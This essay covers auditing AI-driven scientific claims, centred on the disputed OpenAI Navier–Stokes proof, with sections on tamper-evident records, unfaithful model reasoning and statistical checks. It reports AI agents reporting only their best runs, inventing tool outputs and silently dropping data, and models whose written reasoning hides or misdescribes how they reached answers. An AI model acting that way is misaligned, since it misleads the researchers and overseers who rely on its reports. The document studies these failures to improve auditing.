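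Buckmaster said in a public statement that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and said he got no answer. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

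The pair's unpublished work could have influenced the proof in at least three ways, and OpenAI has answered each differently.

- A person or an agent could have opened the drafts. OpenAI denies this outright. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.
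- OpenAI could have trained the model on the drafts. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) called it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. A day later the company told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. Those months include the pair's breakthrough in mid-August. As worded, though, the statement does not cover older prompts or any that Alpöge entered.
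- News of the pair's progress could have told OpenAI what to try. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort. It says it had heard that two Millennium problems were solved, and only later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

The proofs alone do not show whether there was a leak. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. But both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which could explain the similarity without a leak. OpenAI also says that it gave its agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, and that the agents first solved a version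 of the Euler problem without a force.

La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* still reported in late November that nobody knew for certain what had happened. The suspicion is unproven, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to confirm the denials.

### What a record has to answer

The day after the announcement, Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematicians should borrow a standard from experimental science and require anyone who publishes a proof made with AI agents to explain in detail how they used the agents. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI later called for such details and asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on unreleased models.

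Some readers of Woit's post objected that nobody asks human mathematicians for a log of their thoughts, and that a Lean proof can be checked without one. This is a good objection if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But OpenAI also presented the proof as evidence of how capable its models are, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much help the model had. To determine that, outsiders would need a record that lets them answer six questions.

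| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system given? | Versions of the problem, then its own Euler result and summaries of other agents' work | The exact prompts and the training data |
| What could it look up? | A cached copy of the internet | What the copy contained, and its date |
| Which model ran? | An unreleased model, which OpenAI replaced with a further-trained version during the effort | What each version had learned from |
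| What did people decide? | Which problems to try, and when to move agents to Navier–Stokes | Whether rumours affected these choices |
| How many attempts failed? | Total messages and output for all the problems | How many groups of agents failed, and how |
| What does each claim rest on? | A paper and Lean code | Which source or earlier step suggested each idea |

OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents were running at once in the group that found the proof. By its figures, the Navier–Stokes effort used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (pieces of words), out of 300 billion for all the problems. More than half the output went to other problems, which a success rate would have to include. Willison (2026) calculated that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which fits OpenAI's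 own estimate of several million.

The same questions apply to Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) describes it as an Anthropic project with academic mathematicians, while Buckmaster calls it a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the pair admitted using Anthropic's internal models.

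### The parts of a usable record

A record should identify the exact data, code and software behind a result. For each file, researchers can store a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the hash changes completely, so an auditor can quickly confirm that a file is the original. The record should also list the software versions, any random seeds and the exact model version, not just the product name.

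The tool log lists every search and command, with its result. It should include the text of each page the agent read, since web pages change.

Each claim needs a link to the analysis or paper it rests on. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that OpenAI effectively plagiarised his research in a proof about packing balls into spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own but that had appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and others. A reader could have caught the problem, or at least known where to look, if the record had linked that step to a source or stated that the model had searched for one and found none.

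The record should also include people's decisions. Mondaq's *AI, Attribution And A Race To Solve Decades Long Maths Problems* advises companies to note from the first day who defined the problem, who made the important judgement calls and who checked the AI's output. In early 2026 OpenAI tried the First Proof challenge, a set of problems from mathematicians' own research, with what it called limited human supervision. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Unlike OpenAI's general description, a log would show how often they did this and whether their prompts revealed where a mistake was.

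Researchers can also register a time-stamped hypothesis before they test it, and they don't have to reveal it straight away. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that the First Proof mathematicians uploaded encrypted solutions that would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February. The registry needs to show how many hypotheses each team has registered, so that nobody can reveal only the successes.

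Finally, the log should be *tamper-evident*, so that outsiders can tell if somebody has changed it. A common method calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*),

where *H* is the hash function. Changing entry 5 changes *h*₅ and every later hash. If the researchers send the latest hash to a public archive each evening, they cannot quietly rewrite that day's work afterwards. But the method does not stop anyone from entering something false or leaving something out in the first place.

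### From raw data to a published claim

Suppose an AI agent reports that a compound slows a bacterium's growth by 20%, and that it does so by disrupting the cell wall. The laboratory grew 24 treated and 24 untreated cultures. With a full record, an auditor could trace this result from start to finish.

| Stage | What the auditor opens | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The instrument's file and the hash stored that day | The hash matches, and all 48 cultures are there |
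| Plan | The registered hypothesis and rules | The agent may drop a culture only if a microscope shows contamination |
| First analysis | The log of every run | With all 48 cultures, growth slowed by 15% |
| Human decisions | Messages to the agent | A researcher then wrote that four treated cultures "look odd" |
| Cleaning | The script and the tool log | The agent dropped those four, and nobody had used a microscope |
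| Claim about growth | The run linked to the sentence | The 20% comes from the second analysis, without the four cultures |
| Claim about the cell wall | The cited paper | Its authors tested a different compound |

Relative to a growth rate of 1 for untreated cultures, the 20 treated cultures that the agent kept averaged 0.80 and the four it dropped averaged 1.10. The average for all 24 is (20 × 0.80 + 4 × 1.10)/24 = 0.85. The auditor would conclude that the data support a slowdown of about 15% and that the explanation is a guess. The four cultures may have been contaminated, but the record contains no evidence of it. Somebody who only reran the final script would have got 20% again and noticed no problem.

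### Standards and disclosure rules

Researchers can use existing standards for such records. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes a result's history in terms of entities (things such as files), activities (such as running a script) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the example, the cleaning run is an activity that used the raw file and generated a cleaned table, and the AI agent and the researcher are both associated with it. Software can follow these links backwards from a published number. RO-Crate, another standard, packages the files with a machine-readable description of what each one is and where it came from.

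PROV was not designed with language models in mind. In 2025 a team led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed an extension, PROV-AGENT, that adds prompts, model responses and tool calls to the same chain of links. A record can follow any of these formats perfectly and still omit failed runs, so someone also has to require that records be complete.

Journals and conferences have mostly asked for much less. NeurIPS 2025 asked authors to describe their use of language models only where it was an important or unusual part of the method, and ICLR 2026 required them to disclose any use. The Committee on Publication Ethics says AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. *Authorship in the AI Age* quotes this position in discussing an OpenAI paper that names only the company as author. It suggests that OpenAI list everyone who worked on the model, with at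 least one contact person. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Its recommendations include disclosing the use of AI and properly attributing earlier research, according to Scientific American. An author can usually satisfy rules like these in a few sentences, without releasing a prompt or counting failed attempts.

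AI systems vary in the records they keep. The yeast robot Adam has one of the most thorough. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had linked 6.6 million growth measurements to a logical description of the experiments, divided into more than 10,000 nested units. This was possible partly because Adam reasoned in formal logic. Among systems built on language models, Kosmos cites code or a paper for each statement, but OpenAI included the prompts for only ten of the proofs in its October release.

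Some evidence suggests that fuller records help auditors find errors. Nihar Shah's group caught AI research agents reporting only their best runs, and found that such failures were far easier to detect with the logs and code than from the finished paper alone. That test covered a few known types of failure in two systems. A stronger test would plant errors in many projects, randomly give auditors either the paper or the full record, and compare how many errors each group found per hour. Time matters because spending a month searching a record may help less than spending it on new experiments.

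### Why a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also model output and may leave out what determined the answer, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached a result. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. These rates may be higher or lower for newer models.

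A model's written explanation can also describe a method the model did not use. When Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Written reasoning is still useful for deciding what to check. For example, if the Navier–Stokes agents' logs contained unusual notation from Buckmaster's unpublished drafts, that would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that there was no leak, because a model trained on a draft could use its ideas without citing it, and probably could not identify it as the source.

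### When the records cannot be public

Outsiders often cannot rerun the system. OpenAI had not released the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof and was still training it while that work was under way, so anyone who gained access later would be testing a different model. Companies also retire older models. The remedy is to keep a frozen copy of every version that contributed to an important result.

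Training data are harder to disclose, because they can include trade secrets and other people's private conversations. An auditor could start with the account settings. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on content from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on content from business products by default. The Next Web lists which products and plans the pair used among the facts that would help settle the dispute. If their sessions were eligible for training, the auditor could search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts, but this would miss paraphrases and less direct uses. Willison complains that nobody outside the companies knows what "used to improve model performance" means in practice.

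OpenAI could also give the same prompts to a model it had frozen before the pair began their project. If that model found the proof, the drafts were evidently not needed, though the newer model might have used them anyway. A failure would show very little, since the older model would be weaker. The test could also cost millions of dollars.

Researchers cannot rely on the law for access to these records. Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that AI companies write their own terms of service, which may let them keep what users enter. Trade secret law may not help either if a court decides that a researcher gave up secrecy by typing the work into an AI tool. Regulators can act against misleading privacy promises, but establishing who had an idea first this way is slow.

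In biology, publishing a complete log can be dangerous. A log of how an AI agent made a virus spread more easily would help anyone who wanted to repeat the work. The researchers can instead publish the log's hash and a description of the result, and show the log only to people with a reason to see it and the training to handle it.

Even an auditor with full access could not read everything. The Navier–Stokes output would take about 740 years to read without a break, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Random sampling, which works well for estimating how many claims in a report are true, is a poor way to find a rare event. If three of the 2.7 million messages revealed a leak, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor would have to search for particular names, phrases and dates, probably with an AI tool, after planting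 a few test messages to measure how many the tool finds.

Letting a few trusted people see what the public cannot would partly solve most of these problems. When a company announces a result, it could publish hashes of the frozen models, prompts, cached web pages and logs, and place the files themselves in *escrow*, where an independent body holds them under agreed conditions. If a dispute arose, auditors bound by confidentiality would publish answers to a short list of questions. In the Navier–Stokes case, the questions might include whether any version of the model had trained on either mathematician's sessions, and who first suggested using a force, and when. The complainants should help write the questions and choose the auditors, since a company that controlled both could avoid awkward questions.

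The auditors could also reveal a single message without exposing the rest. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, where each is calculated from the two below it, proving that one of 2.7 million messages belongs to the original log takes only 22 other hashes, because 2²² is more than 2.7 million.

Escrow cannot record what people tell each other. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor recalled a researcher who described a problem and a general approach to someone at another university. That person soon posted a similar result, and the researcher could do little about it. Buckmaster still uses AI tools but avoids entering ideas he considers original, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He worries that this will not be enough, because grant reviewers may be using language models to summarise proposals.

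## Combining checks and judgement in one assessment

A claim of discovery usually contains several smaller claims, and no single check covers all of them. Evaluators therefore have to divide the claim, check each part by a suitable method, and combine the results without counting the same evidence twice.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Suppose an AI system reports that an enzyme called NVX3 causes scarring in diseased kidneys, and that an existing asthma drug would treat kidney disease by blocking the enzyme. Both the enzyme and the drug are invented for this example. The report reads like one hypothesis but contains at least nine claims.

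| Part of the claim | Kind of check | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited papers exist and support the report | Mechanical | Look up each citation |
| NVX3 is more active in scarred kidneys in the data | Mechanical | Rerun the code and correct for the number of genes tested |
| Nobody has proposed this before | Partly mechanical | Search papers and patents, which can refute the claim but not prove it |
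| The drug blocks NVX3 at a dose people can take | Experiment | Test the drug on the enzyme |
| The drug reduces scarring in kidney cells | Experiment | Treat cultured cells and compare them with controls |
| It does so by blocking NVX3 | Experiment | Repeat the test in cells without NVX3 |
| The drug helps patients | Experiment | Run a clinical trial, which takes years |
| Cultured cells resemble a diseased kidney closely enough | Judgement | Ask kidney specialists |
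| This disease deserves the money more than another | Judgement | Ask funders and patients |

Specialists' judgements affect how much weight the experimental results deserve. If specialists doubt that cultured cells behave like a diseased kidney, a good result in the cells does little to support the claim about patients. A bad result also needs interpreting because, as King points out, a failed prediction can be due to a wrong hypothesis, a faulty instrument, a contaminated sample or a mistaken analysis. The laboratory can narrow down the cause by also testing a drug that is known to reduce scarring. If that drug has no effect either, the problem is probably with the experiment.

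Evaluators should record the evidence for each part of an assessment before they form an overall opinion. The grading instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) require the grader to write down the strongest quotation supporting each claim, or note that there is none, then score the claim 0 or 1, and give an overall verdict only at the end. This makes it harder for enthusiasm about an idea to raise every score. Such enthusiasm may partly explain why ratings of AI ideas, even for novelty, fell after people carried them out.

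Splitting the claim also shows how many things must be true for it to hold. Suppose evaluators give the data analysis a 90% chance of holding up. If it does, they give the drug a 30% chance of working in cells. If the drug works in cells, they give it a 60% chance of doing so through NVX3 and, if that is also true, a 10% chance of helping patients. The probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 1.6%, so the report's headline is very probably wrong even though most of its sentences may be correct.

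### Adding a second reviewer

In the opening section's example, 10% of 1,000 claims were true, and a reviewer accepted 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Suppose a second reviewer with the same accuracy reads the same claims, and evaluators keep only those both accept.

| Reviewers | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 180 | 31% |
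| Two, with independent errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Two, with identical errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The reviewers are independent if the second is no more likely to accept a false claim that the first accepted than any other false claim, and the same holds for true claims. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9. A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing, and even a moderate correlation between their mistakes removes most of the benefit. Requiring both reviewers to accept a claim also means rejecting 36 of the 100 true claims, compared with 20 for one reviewer.

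Two AI judges are probably far from independent, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. King similarly points out that ten papers analysing the same data set are not ten independent confirmations. A reviewer and a laboratory test fail for different reasons, so they should usually make a better pair than two reviewers. Evaluators can measure how much two checks' failures overlap by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many both miss.

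The second reviewer should also not see the first one's verdict. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks.

Searching for errors may be a better use of such a partnership. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with audit agents that can search its complete record and rerun its analyses. The paper reports that scientists working with these agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand. In its test with planted errors, the comparison group had only the paper and the code, so some of the gain may have come from the fuller record. The result still fits the earlier finding that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. An AI system can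 look for possible errors, and an expert can then decide which are real.

### Correcting many AI judgements with a few expert ones

Suppose an AI judge accepts 85% of 5,000 claims. The sample is so large that the standard error is only half a percentage point, but the judge may be too lenient. *Prediction-powered inference* measures this bias on a small sample that experts have also checked, and subtracts it from the 85%.

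Experts check 100 claims drawn at random from the same source, with these results:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 69 | 16 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 11 |

The judge accepts 85 of these claims and the experts accept 73, so the judge is too generous by 12 points. The corrected rate for the large sample is 85% − 12% = 73%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which in this case leads to

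standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *g*²)/*m*),

where *p* = 0.85 is the judge's acceptance rate on *n* = 5,000 claims, *d* = 0.20 is the share of the *m* = 100 checked claims on which judge and expert disagree, and *g* = 0.12 is the judge's excess. The result is about 4.3 points. The expert labels alone would give the same 73% with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the 5,000 AI judgements are worth about five extra expert checks.

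A judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time saves almost nothing. Much of that agreement could occur by chance, since a judge that accepted 85% of claims at random would agree with these experts about 66% of the time.

A refined version gets more out of the same judge by giving its verdicts less weight:

corrected rate = λ × (judge's rate on all claims) + average of (expert − λ × judge) on the checked claims,

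where each verdict counts as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a good choice of λ it is never less precise than the expert labels alone. In the example the best λ is about 0.55, which lowers the standard error to 4.0 points. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of expert checks saved is about *R*², the square of the correlation between judge and experts. The correlation here is 0.44, so the saving is about 19%.

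A better judge would help far more. If it disagreed with the experts on only four of the 100 claims, accepting three that they rejected and rejecting one that they accepted, the standard error would be about 2.1 points even without the refinement. Experts alone would need to check more than 400 claims to match that.

The method depends on how evaluators choose which claims to check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume this choice doesn't depend on earlier results. If evaluators send experts only the claims that look suspicious, the bias measured on those claims won't apply to the rest, though newer versions can adjust for some kinds of selection. The corrected figure estimates the share of claims that experts would accept, which may differ from the share that are true. Where laboratory results exist, evaluators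 can use them in place of expert labels. Either way, the method estimates an overall rate and can't identify which accepted claims are wrong.

### Collecting evidence one test at a time

An AI agent can test one hypothesis in many ways, and it usually sees one result before choosing the next test. This is a problem for ordinary *p*-values, because an agent that keeps testing until it gets a *p*-value below 0.05 will get one far more than 5% of the time when there is no effect.

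*E-values* let evaluators look at results as they arrive and stop whenever they like. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the payout from a $1 bet that is at best fair when there is no effect. Such a bet can return $20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average payout would exceed $1. An e-value of 20 therefore corresponds to a 5% error rate. The evaluator can bet the whole payout on the next test, so e-values from successive valid tests multiply.

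One way to turn a *p*-value into an e-value is

*e* = 0.5 × *p*^(−0.5).

For *p* = 0.01 this gives 0.5/0.1 = 5. A second valid test with the same result brings the total to 25, which is above the threshold of 20. A test with *p* = 1 gives 0.5 and halves the total. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns that the freedom to stop at any time makes real effects harder to detect. In this example, Fisher's older method would combine the two results into a *p*-value of 0.001, while an e-value of 25 is only as strong as a *p*-value of 0.04. Fisher's method, however, needs independent tests planned in advance.

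*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built around this idea. One agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true. A language model checks that the proposed test is relevant, and a second agent runs it on existing data. The system then converts the test's *p*-value into a measure of evidence called an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. It stops when the product passes a threshold or the budget runs out. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system, the threshold was 10, the reciprocal of the 10% target error rate.

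| Test | *p*-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Do proteins from ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway bind each other? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | |
| Do rare ZAP70 mutations go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

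The final total implies that the test with no result counted as *p* = 1.

The 10% error rate holds only under three assumptions, and an agent or its developer can break each of them.

- If the main hypothesis is false, every effect the agent tests for must be absent too. The tissue comparison in the ZAP70 example may fail this condition. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway are both active in immune cells, so their activity could rise and fall together even if neither regulates the other.
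- Each test has to be valid given everything the agent has already seen. POPPER's agents choose tests from descriptions of the data, without seeing the values. An agent that tried five analyses and reported the best would break this assumption, and so might a model trained on papers about the same public databases. Overlapping data cause trouble as well. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that e-values with an unknown dependence can be averaged but not multiplied, so two values of 5 from the same patients might count as only 5.
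- The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far. A developer who restarts the system after a failure and reports only the run that passed has thrown away evidence.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of real data sets, which removes the relationships between them.

| Test collection | False hypotheses accepted | Same, without the relevance check | True hypotheses accepted |
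|---|---|---|---|
| Six fields, from biology to economics | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% |

With the relevance check, the error rates were close to or below the 10% target. They might be higher in practice, because real data often contain genuine but misleading correlations that appear to support a false hypothesis, and shuffling removes most of these. The results also depended heavily on the model. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same formula, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Huang and colleagues found that the most common causes of failure were misread *p*-values (35.9%) and poorly designed tests (28.1%). In 17.2% of cases, the test did not follow from the hypothesis.

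Nine computational biologists who did the interleukin-2 task took almost ten times as long and had similar error rates, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

Most accepted claims can be false even when the error rate is controlled. If POPPER accepted 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it would accept 60 true and 90 false claims from the 1,000 in the base-rate example, so 40% of the accepted claims would be true. If an independent reviewer with the accuracy assumed earlier then screened those 150, about 48 true and 18 false claims would remain.

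*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) points out that POPPER tests one hypothesis at a time. Evaluators can use a stricter rule to limit the expected share of false claims among those accepted to 5%. Out of *K* hypotheses, they accept the *k* with the highest e-values only if each e-value is at least *K*/(0.05*k*). Accepting 50 of 1,000 hypotheses would require e-values of at least 400, so 25 would be far too low.

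### Choosing what to test in the laboratory

When testing a single hypothesis, it makes sense to start with cheap tests that could rule it out. For NVX3, suppose rerunning the analysis costs $200, the cell test $14,000 and the test in cells without NVX3 $20,000, for a total of $34,200. If the laboratory runs them in this order and stops at the first failure, the average cost would be about $18,200, based on the probabilities given earlier. Only 16% of such hypotheses would reach the far more expensive trial in patients.

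Choosing between hypotheses is harder. King suggests ranking published claims for replication by importance, uncertainty and feasibility. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) gives a formula for choosing experiments. It adds the expected usefulness of the result to its expected information gain, then subtracts cost and risk. A very informative test can still be a poor choice if nobody would act on the result.

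Long shots are the hardest to rank. Suppose a discovery worth 10 points has a 30% chance of being true, and one worth 100 points has a 3% chance. Both have an expected value of 3 points. But few experts can tell a 3% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the second discovery's expected value would be only 1 point. A laboratory could reasonably set aside a few places for long shots instead of relying on a precise ranking.

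The assessment should also reserve some tests for claims drawn at random, including claims that the reviewers rejected. If a laboratory can test ten claims a month, it might choose eight by priority and draw one at random from the accepted claims and one from the rejected. After a year or two, the random draws would give a rough estimate of how often accepted claims are false and rejected claims are true. The claims chosen by priority can't provide this estimate, because people picked them for being promising.

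### Stating confidence before the result is in

Many claims will wait years for a decisive test, and people will use them in the meantime. Li proposes a ladder of seven levels that matches the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. Applied to the kidney example, it might look like this:

| Level | Evidence so far | What a report could state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The idea fits the literature | An AI system proposed that NVX3 causes kidney scarring |
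| 1 | The data analysis passes its checks | NVX3 is more active in scarred kidneys in this data set |
| 2 | A controlled experiment | The drug reduced scarring in these cultured cells |
| 3 | Independent data or another laboratory | A second laboratory found the same effect |
| 4 | Interventions and negative controls | The drug works in these cells by blocking NVX3 |
| 5 | Replication under varied conditions | Blocking NVX3 reduces scarring in several kidney diseases |
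| 6 | Evidence of safety and benefit in use | The drug can treat kidney disease |

Li thinks much of the evidence from AI science systems is around levels 1 to 3, while public descriptions drift towards levels 4 to 6. Writers should therefore follow each claim by naming the stronger claim that the evidence does not yet support. For example, someone reporting on Google's leukaemia trial could write that some of the drugs the system proposed were active against particular cell lines, but that nobody has shown that they treat the disease. The same applies to titles and press releases, since a careful sentence in the paper doesn't correct a misleading headline.

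The levels need not come in this order. One laboratory could show that the drug works through NVX3 before anybody else repeats the experiment, and the claim would then have the evidence for level 4 but not level 3. Listing the kinds of evidence is therefore safer than giving only the highest level. Li also accepts that each field has to define its own levels, since a machine-checked theorem doesn't need a second laboratory.

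Wording alone gives readers little idea of how likely a claim is, so evaluators should also give a probability for a specific result. "Promising" can't be scored later, unlike "We give a 30% chance that the drug will reduce collagen in cultured kidney cells by at least 20%, in a test due by June 2027." Evaluators should also name the result that would make them abandon the claim. Success in the trial in patients needs its own, much lower probability. When evaluators change an estimate, they should keep the old one on record so that readers can see what changed it.

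Wang and colleagues designed a challenge of this kind for Parkinson's disease. An AI system ranks existing compounds, gives its confidence in each and explains how the leading ones might work. It must submit all of this before the organisers reveal the sealed comparison data. An admission that the evidence is insufficient is also scored. The top candidates then go to a cell-survival test whose results don't exist yet.

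### One score or several?

Several recent proposals for assessing AI science divide the assessment into parts and mostly avoid combining them into a single score. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that the evidence may support claims about a result's correctness, significance and cost to different degrees. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) also grades the evidence by whether it is reported in a paper, visible in the code and logs, or independently reproduced. A system's report that it has reproduced its own result doesn't count as independent reproduction until the evaluator has rerun the work.

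| Proposal | What it assesses | Does it give a total? |
|---|---|---|
| King | Nine criteria, including correctness, novelty, explanation and safety | No |
| Li | Seven aspects of the evidence, such as directness, independence and failed cases | Only to flag overstated claims |
| *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* | Completeness, validation, repeated improvement and record-keeping | No, it reports four scores |
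| Wang and colleagues | The outcome, and six aspects of how the system worked | It keeps outcome and process apart |

King's list is the broadest and most demanding. His standard for explanation is a controlled study of whether people perform better after learning what the system found. Few projects would have the resources to meet all nine standards, so the list is probably more useful for judging a major announcement than for screening thousands of claims. For screening, a short checklist with 0-or-1 answers is more practical.

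The case for a single score is that somebody eventually has to choose between candidates. A laboratory with one free place has to rank them, and if nobody states how much novelty should count relative to correctness, the person choosing will decide that privately. Separate scores also let a developer advertise whichever of the nine looks best.

King objects that "a single score would conceal consequential trade-offs". Adding points also lets strength in one area make up for a fatal weakness in another. Suppose correctness is worth 40 points, and novelty and significance are worth 30 each. A false claim that would be new and important if true could get 60 points, while a correct but modest result might get 40 + 10 + 5 = 55.

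A reasonable compromise is to treat some failures as disqualifying before combining any scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, void any run in which the agent invented a tool's output. The same could apply to a formal statement that doesn't match the question, or to a refuted claim that the conclusion depends on. Evaluators can then publish the separate scores and calculate a total only for a particular decision, stating the weights they used. They should also recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights. If the top candidates change, the choice depends on what the funder values, and checking the claims further may not settle it.
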